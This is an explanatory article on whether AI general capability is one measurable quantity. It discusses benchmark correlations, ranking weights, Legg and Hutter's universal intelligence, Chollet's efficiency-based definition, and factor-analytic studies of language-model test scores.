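# Is general capability a single quantity in AI systems?

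## What would it mean for AI capability to be one quantity?

General capability is the supposed single quantity that an AI system has more or less of across all kinds of task. People rely on the idea whenever they call one system more capable than another without saying at what. Researchers disagree about whether such a quantity exists. Those who doubt it speak of a capability profile, which lists a system's levels on many separate abilities, such as mathematics, writing and finding flaws in software, without adding them up.

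On either view, a capability is what a system can do on a kind of task when prompted properly and given the tools it needs. In everyday use, "general" refers to breadth, meaning how many different things a system can do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that in psychology, "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, or how far those who do well at one also do well at the others. A group of systems could have great breadth and show no such correlation, so breadth alone does not settle whether capability is one quantity.

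### From training to test scores

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text, and often images and audio, through the network and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. This produces a base model with a broad range of information. Post-training then refines the base model. One main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

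The stages of training teach a model different things. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses the usual measure of pretraining, pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text that developers kept out of the training data. This loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

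Training also takes a great deal of arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is called a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives the safety report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years for that, so developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips together for weeks or months. Researchers still need tests to find out what a model can do, because training compute measures only what went into it.

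A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified contains software problems. The result is usually a percentage, which takes some care to interpret. For instance, guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, so a score of 25% on that test shows no ability.

Even a careful score is only evidence of an ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who reads a score as a capability has already adopted a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. The common practice of averaging scores across questions comes from classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. When a person takes a long test, lucky guesses and lapses of attention roughly cancel out. Language models often make more systematic errors.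 Rewording a question can raise or lower a model's score, and because most benchmarks contain only one wording of each question, these effects don't cancel out.

In *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark study of Chinese models, systems specialised for working as agents scored 74.8 on tool use, while general commercial models scored 62.4. The specialised systems had trained on the exact command format the test required. The general models reasoned better but often lost points for wordy output or for failing to use that format. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the form of their output, so the scores alone don't show that the general models were worse at using tools.

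### Four claims

When people say that capability is one quantity, they may mean any of four things:

1. One number summarises test results well.
2. One number ranks systems correctly.
3. Equal steps in the number are equal steps in capability.
4. One underlying ability causes the results.

The list runs roughly from weak to strong, but the order isn't strictly logical. One ability could cause every result even if nobody could tell whether two increases in it were equal. Still, people often offer evidence for the modest claim about summaries as if it supported the other claims.

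That modest claim is the easiest to check. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single number can summarise their results with little loss of information. In *Benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared 17 benchmarks pair by pair using rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that one order doesn't help predict the other. The median across all pairs is 0.73. It falls only from 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category to 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

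*ReLE*, by contrast, reports an average correlation of only 0.26 across its 22 dimensions, so a model's language score does little to predict its reasoning score. The two studies used different tests and models, and the specialised systems in *ReLE* may have lowered its average. How well one number summarises capability depends on which tests and models are included. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggests that a general score would look much less impressive if researchers gave IQ tests to AI models and AI benchmarks to people.

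Benchmark scores can look one-dimensional on one reasonable test and not quite one-dimensional on another, because a good summary can still omit useful information. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) with results on all of twelve benchmarks. A single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores, and a standard statistical rule for counting dimensions kept only that one. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, three dimensions predicted better than one. The advantage was modest. It held for the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods built on decision trees.

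### Why a ranking needs weights

Ranking AI systems by a single number requires more justification than summarizing their results with one, because the number can fit the results well on average and still put a particular pair of systems in an order that nobody has justified. The following example uses three imaginary models and two tests.

| Model | Maths | Writing | Average, equal weights | Average, 70% maths |
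|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 78 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 75 | 73 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 52.5 | 55.5 |

A and B each beat C on both tests, so C comes last however much weight we give to maths. One system dominates another in this way when it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one.

Neither A nor B dominates the other. Let *w* be the share of the weight that goes to maths. A's average is then 90*w* + 50(1 − *w*) = 50 + 40*w*, and B's is 70*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 − 10*w*. The two are equal at *w* = 0.6, so A beats B only if maths carries more than 60% of the weight, and we can't tell from the scores whether it should.

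A profile therefore gives a partial order, in which only some pairs of systems can be ranked. Turning it into a single ranking requires weights. A company using a model to write letters would choose different weights from a regulator worried about cyberattacks. Often nobody chooses them deliberately. For example, if a suite happens to contain seven maths tests and three writing tests, a plain average gives maths 70% of the weight and ranks A first. Statistical methods can derive weights from the pattern of scores, but those weights reflect what separates the models in the sample, which may not be what anyone cares about. Lewis holds that there is no canonical answer to how heavily general ability should weigh mathematics against verbal performance.

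How much this matters in practice depends on how often real models resemble A and B. If all profiles had the same shape and differed only in overall level, every choice of weights would produce the same ranking. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports profiles close to this pattern. Its estimates on eight dimensions differ in overall level between systems but have broadly similar shapes, with language and memory for facts near the top and action planning near the bottom.

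Crossings also appear elsewhere. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted one capability number per model and then looked at where the resulting predictions failed. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), a benchmark on the narrow task of generating graphs (networks of points and links), no model came first at every level of difficulty and on every dimension of quality. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a system can narrowly miss first place on one combination of difficulty and quality while many pairs of lower-ranked systems may still have a clear order.

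### Equal steps and common causes

Suppose everyone agreed on equal weights, so that C scores 52.5, A 70 and B 75. A's lead over C is then three and a half times B's lead over A in points, but it may not be three and a half times as large in capability.

The sizes of differences between averages can be compared only if the averages form an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. On the Celsius scale, for example, the rise from 20 to 30 degrees is half the rise from 100 to 120, and it is still half after conversion to Fahrenheit.

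Test scores come with no such guarantee. If the figures in the table are percentages of correct answers, a statistician might reasonably convert them to log-odds, the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones, because going from 90% to 95% halves the errors while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. With equal weights, C then scores 0.10, A 1.10 and B 1.12. The order is the same as before, but the gap between C and A is now more than fifty times the gap between A and B. The break-even weight on maths also changes, from 60% to about 51%. Only dominance is unaffected, because stretching a test's scale unevenly never changes which system did better on it.

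Any statement about the speed of progress depends on whether capability can be measured in equal units. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the organisation's index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. This follows arithmetically from the scores, but it shows that capability itself grew almost twice as fast only if each point on the index represents the same increase in capability.

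To show that AI capability is one quantity, we would want independent measures that agree on the size of each step in capability, as early thermometers with different liquids more or less agreed on temperature. Lewis argues that AI measures fail even this test, because the index has risen roughly linearly while time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, has grown exponentially. He thinks the measures can still rank systems roughly but can't show exactly how far apart they are.

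The claim about causes concerns what produces the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities that each need their own work, and developers improve them all together because customers want them all. AlphaGo fits the contingent picture, since it beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep one, because learning to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks.

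Benchmark scores would look much the same whether capability is one quantity or several abilities that improve together, so more correlations will not settle the question. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half the variation in the leading dimension. Newer models have better data, better methods and more post-training, which could improve a dozen unrelated abilities at once. Training a model heavily on one kind of task and measuring how its performance on others changes would provide stronger evidence. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that never appeared in their training and checking whether the results follow the general score, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

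### Who relies on one number

Several practices already treat capability as one quantity. Epoch AI describes its Epoch Capabilities Index as combining many benchmarks into a single "general capability" scale. Some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Forecasters give a year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work, as though all the relevant abilities would arrive together.

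Defenders of a single measure mostly argue that it is useful. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, write that it is "of course not the case" that one number cleanly captures a model's capabilities. They use one number for simplicity, and report that the results fit expert judgement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that most methods in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from pretraining. He proposes perplexity, a restatement of pretraining loss, as a common measure for developers and a basis for shared safety standards.

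The sceptics object to different things. Lewis mainly attacks the spacing of the scale and grants that the single axis holds up better. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that one to three underlying capabilities are inconsistent with the uneven performance of real models, and proposes measuring a set of abilities defined in advance. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* keeps the index's method but uses four skill axes. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

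Anyone who wants to measure capability with one number must also choose which number to use. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149.

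## Can intelligence be defined as a single number?

A number for capability could come from a definition of intelligence instead of benchmarks, if the definition were precise enough. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed such a definition in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed what psychologists and AI researchers had written and condensed it into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that statement mathematically.

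An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that notices can change its guess and earn more. Almost any game, puzzle or test can take this form.

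The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20.

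The result is a single number because the formula is a weighted sum of expected rewards, much like a weighted average of benchmark scores. Some environments have to count for more than others because a fixed total weight can't be divided equally among infinitely many environments.

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same kind of problem, and with these weights it scores higher, on average, if it acts on the simpler explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure performance across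 many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these particular weights.

The formula gives some sensible rankings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

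Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on an approximate version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward. This makes measurement difficult, but a quantity can exist even if we can only estimate it. The more serious problem is with Legg and Hutter's claim that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

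### Whose shortest program?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program written in its language. Changing the machine changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. This hardly matters for predicting a sequence, because a different machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains.

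The choice of machine can change how agents rank, because each extra bit in K halves an environment's weight. Suppose one machine needs 3 bits to describe a maze and 6 to describe a card game, while another needs 6 for the maze and 3 for the game. Agent P has an expected reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the game, and agent Q has the reverse. If we count only these two environments, P scores 0.114 and Q scores 0.027 on the first machine. On the second machine their scores swap, although the length of each description differs by only 3 bits.

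Legg and Hutter knew that relative intelligence could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect could be. They describe an environment in which an agent's first action earns it either the maximum reward forever or nothing. A valid weighting can give this environment 99.9% of the weight. Any agent that happens to choose the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and any agent that chooses the other scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

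With similar constructions, they prove that AIXI can score close to 0 while another agent scores close to 1. Any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like.

An agent that dominated another would rank higher under any weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all computable environments. Two agents that behave differently must at some point choose different actions after the same history. One possible environment rewards the first agent forever after that choice and never rewards the second, and another does the opposite. Over a short list of tests, however, one system often dominates another.

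Universal intelligence is a single number once somebody fixes the reference machine, because every agent then has an exact score on one scale. But the scale isn't objective, since a ranking depends on the machine as well as the agents, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one machine to another. The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. Perhaps the agents people actually build would keep roughly the same order on any reasonable machine. Showing that would require a definition of a reasonable machine, and Leike and Hutter report no successful one. One proposal is to require that programs translate easily between the chosen machine and some standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

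### Does any learner do better than another?

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to undermine the idea of general ability. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states a well-known version, in which every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right on average across all problems with yes-or-no answers.

Suppose a learner has seen the yes-or-no answers to a thousand examples and must guess the next. Of all the ways to assign answers that agree with the first thousand, exactly half give the next example a yes and half give it a no. Any guess is therefore right in half of them, so even a sophisticated learner does no better than chance on average.

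The argument assumes that every possible assignment of answers is equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this assumption already implies that past examples provide no evidence about new ones. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they give simple environments more weight.

Real-world problems don't seem to be an even sample of all possible problems either. Almost all strings of a given length are close to random, and fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real data compress far more than that. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images, and trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks learned patterns that carried over to new examples.

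This is good evidence that one learner can do well on many real problems, so the theorems give little reason to deny that a system can be broadly capable. They do show that "better learner" means better on some distribution of problems. Calling a learner better is far more useful if we mean on the real world's distribution rather than the uniform one, but nobody has written the real world's distribution down, and it may not match the one in Legg and Hutter's formula. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that you wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because a system that starts out knowing about driving would do better on our roads.

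### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejects a universal scale and proposes measuring intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes this from skill, which is performance at a task. Developers can increase a system's skill by training it on enough data. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

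In simplified form, each task adds this much to a system's intelligence:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full definition allows for different courses of training and averages over all the tasks in a stated scope. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the simplest solution to the training examples would need many changes to work on the test. Priors measure how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience measures the relevant new information it received during training. If two systems begin with equal knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less experience scores higher.

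Chollet's definition can reverse a ranking by performance. Legg and Hutter say they would accept even a gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers as intelligent, provided it did well in enough environments. Under Chollet's definition, the table would score very poorly because its developers had put the answers in beforehand. Capability, meaning what a system can do, is closer to what Legg and Hutter measure, so a person could accept Chollet's number for intelligence and still have no number for capability. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one sign of it.

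Chollet's formula also needs weights, which come from the scope. Each task in the scope has a value, and a task with a value of zero drops out. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence would give high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to the rest. *On the Measure of Intelligence* calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". It compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so we can reasonably speak of general fitness, but even the fittest person couldn't survive on the surface of Venus.

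### The argument in public

The writer Kevin Kelly made a broader case against a single scale in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), also published as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that intelligence is "not a single dimension", so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If there were a single scale, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. Squirrels can remember where they left several thousand acorns, which people can't, but they are much worse than us at other things.

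Princeton CITP's blog post *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, accepts for the sake of argument that intelligence has many dimensions but denies that this makes "smarter" meaningless. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league centre fielder is better than the post's author at all of them. This is a good answer to Kelly's claim that the word is meaningless. It works because the position requires a short list of skills, but it doesn't show how to rank a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence.

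Kelly also says that no mind can be best at everything, because engineering always involves trade-offs. That may be true at the limit, but it is weak evidence about any particular pair of systems. According to Goldblum and colleagues, general neural networks have replaced single-purpose programs in task after task.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a similar dispute in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, then Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His example was chess, which people play worse than machines because people lack the memory to search through many possible moves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes his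 explanation for the illusion, which is that we are general only across "the problems that we can imagine".

Hassabis called this "just plain incorrect" and said that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models resemble Turing machines, and could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

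The two men disagree less than their language suggests, since both accept that human abilities fit some problems better than others. Losing to a computer at chess shows that people aren't the best at everything, but they could still be able to learn a great many things. Hassabis's theoretical argument can't be used to rank systems, because with unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop could run any program that a supercomputer can. Real systems differ because of their limits, as Kelly argued in response to an earlier version of the argument.

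LeCun later joined Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) in writing *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, in which they propose replacing the idea of AGI and argue that AI should specialise. Their goal is a system that could learn to outdo people at every important human task and also do tasks that people cannot. Their definition drops the claim to generality, but anyone who applies it still has to decide which tasks are important.

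## Does one ability explain why test scores rise together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds too. When scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Spearman took this as a sign that a single "general intelligence", or g, influenced all the scores. Language models show the same pattern more strongly than people do, so perhaps they also have one ability that raises all their scores.

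### How to extract a general factor

Suppose many models have taken tests in maths, coding and writing, and their scores correlate like this:

| | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Writing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A researcher first rescales each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which gives the three tests a total variance of 3. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always increase the variance. Here the first component gives maths and coding a weight of 0.61 each and writing a weight of 0.50. Its variance is 2.21, or 74% of the total. A second component contrasts writing with the other two tests and accounts for another 20%, and a third contrasts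 maths with coding and accounts for the rest.

Maths and coding get more weight than writing only because they resemble each other. If the set contained three writing tests and one maths test, writing would get the most weight.

When every correlation is positive, the first component necessarily gives every test a positive weight, so finding a "general" component adds nothing to the finding of positive correlations. Its size isn't independent evidence either. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance, which is 81% for twelve tests that correlate at 0.79. Zhu's twelve benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79, and their first component accounts for 79.4%, close to the 81% expected from the average correlation alone.

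Random numbers also produce a first component with a variance above 1, because in a small sample some columns correlate by chance. Parallel analysis, the usual check, generates many random data sets of the same shape as the real one and keeps a component only if its variance is larger than that of the matching component in 95% of them. For a table of 96 rows and 12 columns like Zhu's, the first component needs a variance above 1.79 and the second above 1.57. The variances in the real data were 9.53 and 0.91, so parallel analysis keeps only the first component.

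Factor analysis, a closely related method, splits each test's variance into a part shared with the other tests and a part unique to that test. Its factors are meant to explain only the shared part. A general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variance. Some studies report a percentage of the total variance and others a percentage of the shared variance, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

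### What the studies found

Ilić and Gignac (2024) published the first large study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Their twelve tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, while in people it is about 0.45 to 0.50. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

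Some of that difference comes from the tests. Machines don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions. Longer tests give more reliable scores, which correlate more strongly. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. Several tests also overlapped. Three combined different subjects from one large knowledge benchmark, MMLU, and correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, which is almost like counting one test three times. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac accept that a narrow set of tests may have inflated their general factor.

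Results are similar for newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks and again found one dominant factor. Krakauer also found one with a small set of well-known models.

| Study | Models with full results | Tests | Share of variance on the leading dimension | Dimensions that parallel analysis supports |
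|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 1 |

The agreement is impressive, but results differ on other tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 tasks from a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logic puzzles to film recommendations. The average correlation was still high, at 0.64, but parallel analysis supported five factors. Kearns had a large sample of models, which reduces chance correlations, so weaker factors can pass parallel analysis. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu's second component, at 0.91, would fail with any number of models. The variety of the tasks probably matters as well.

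The share of variance that one factor accounts for can also depend on the scale used for the scores, and no choice of scale is obviously right. In Kearns's ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. After he converted the scores to log-odds, three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Zhu made a similar conversion, and the leading factor's share rose to 92%.

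Most of this research uses total scores, but *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed individual questions and also found more than one factor. It compared six possible structures using six benchmarks and more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. It favored a strong general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, and rejected both a single factor that explains everything and fully independent benchmarks. Ranking the models by the general factor gave an order similar to the leaderboard's overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The two rankings differed greatly at the very top, where only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% on the general factor.

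A strong leading factor can also appear in a narrow set of tests. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six domains, and one "creativity" factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after the analysis controlled for a measure of reasoning. Creativity could be a separate general ability, or the reasoning measure could have been imperfect and left some general ability behind. Either way, different sets of tests may have different dominant factors.

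### What the leading factor leaves out

Epoch AI looked for a second dimension in the data behind its capability index. The first component accounted for only about half the variance, much less than in the other studies, and the second was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on the second component tended to do well at office tasks, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, while those that scored low tended to do well at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

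Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, which seems to have made its models good at agentic work but not exceptional at advanced maths. A developer could hardly produce such a profile on purpose if one ability determined performance on every task. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for several abilities, which seems right for a component so close to chance. The *ADELE technical blog* objects that the benchmarks mostly tested reasoning and maths, so other dimensions would be hard to see.

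Zhu's study is the most careful test of whether extra dimensions matter. It uses a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model. Of the 548 model configurations listed on 6 July 2026, 421 had enough results to include and 96 had results on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, and the thresholds for judging them, about an hour before capturing the data.

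In a factor analysis with three factors, the leading factor carried 74.5% of the shared variance. (With only one factor, the figure would be 100% by definition.) Zhu expected the four benchmarks that imitate professional work to form their own factor. They didn't under the rule set in advance, but they did cluster together when Zhu extracted three factors anyway. The other two factors corresponded roughly to academic knowledge and to physics and hard reasoning. Both correlated strongly with other factors in the set, so they look like refinements of one main dimension.

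The prediction test gave a different result on the professional benchmarks. A simple average of the other eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in a hidden benchmark's scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero. Three factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks better than the simple average did. The tree-based methods that worked better with the simple average were less accurate on the professional benchmarks to begin with.

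These two results are compatible. Parallel analysis counts a dimension only if it is larger than random data would produce, which is hard to achieve with only 96 rows. A dimension too small to pass that test can still improve predictions. For a rough ranking, 77% may be good enough, but the missing information could matter to someone choosing a model for a particular job.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is getting weaker. He grouped the models by release date and analysed their scores on four tests: MMLU, school arithmetic, competition maths and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four released after that. His explanation is that developers first used the same method, building larger networks and training them on more text, and then diverged as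 some built models that reason at length before answering.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Four models are too few to test anything about four benchmarks, as Krakauer acknowledges, and with seven or eight models, one unusual release could change the percentage a lot. Zhu's newer and much larger sample shows no collapse, but it mixes models from different periods, which raises the percentage.

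Krakauer also removes the leading component from five tests and finds that the remaining correlations are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a trade-off, in which models gain in one ability and lose in another. But the negative average is mostly an arithmetic result of removing the component. The five tests have nearly equal weights in it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model above zero on one test must then be below zero on others, which makes the average correlation among the five tests about −0.25. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition maths still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic still correlates with coding (0.53).

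### A shared trend produces the same correlations

Newer models are better at almost everything. This alone can create a positive manifold among abilities that have nothing to do with one another.

Let a model's score on one ability be *t* + *e*₁ and its score on another be *t* + *e*₂. The term *t* depends only on when developers released the model, while *e*₁ and *e*₂ are unrelated differences between models. Say that *t* has variance *T* across the sample and that *e*₁ and *e*₂ each have variance *N*. The two scores have only *t* in common, so their covariance is *T*, and each has a total variance of *T* + *N*. Their correlation is therefore

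*r* = *T* / (*T* + *N*)

If *T* is 4 and *N* is 1, the correlation is 0.8, even though improving one ability would not affect the other. With twelve such abilities, the first component would account for 82% of the variance, slightly more than Zhu found in real data.

The correlation depends on how much time the sample covers, so the researcher's choice of which models to include can change it. When release dates are spread evenly over a period, *T* grows with the square of the period's length. Suppose *T* is 4 for models from a four-year period. If the sample covers only two years, *T* falls to 1 and the correlation to 0.5. If it covers a single year, *T* falls to 0.25 and the correlation to 0.2.

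Epoch AI warns that its median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks may partly reflect the range of models tested. Its results for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks also have only five models in common.

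To remove the trend, researchers fit a line through each benchmark's scores over time and keep only each model's distance above or below it. These distances are still correlated, so time is not the only thing the abilities have in common. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of the five tests. Removing its effect lowers the average correlation only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share from 90% to 77%.

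In Zhu's data, the leading factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, and parallel analysis still supported one factor. The size of the fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points, found one of 14.9, and reported that the prediction failed. Zhu also reports that the 15-point threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's thesis. When Zhu counted each underlying model only once, the fall was 24 points.

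Removing the trend also removes real progress, so a fall in the correlations doesn't show that the general factor was an illusion. For example, a single ability might drive every test, with a variance of 4 between release dates and 1 among models of the same date. If each test adds its own random error with a variance of 1, any two tests correlate at 5/6, or 0.83. After the adjustment, only the variation among models of the same date remains, and the correlation drops to 1/2 even though the same single ability still drives every test.

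The adjustment can show that something besides time makes models from the same period good or bad at many things together. But that could be another shared input, and the same formula would apply. A well-funded developer can afford a larger network, better data and more post-training, and each might improve a different ability. When Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network), the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. For the 58 configurations where Zhu had training compute, adjusting for both compute and release date explained no more than adjusting for release date alone. No study has removed the effects of data, money and staff as well, since developers publish little about them.

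### Other explanations from psychology

Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether the positive manifold in people has a single cause. Krakauer distinguishes g as the first component of a set of test scores, which is a statistical fact, from g as a real capacity in the mind that causes the scores. A person can accept the statistical fact without believing that such a capacity exists.

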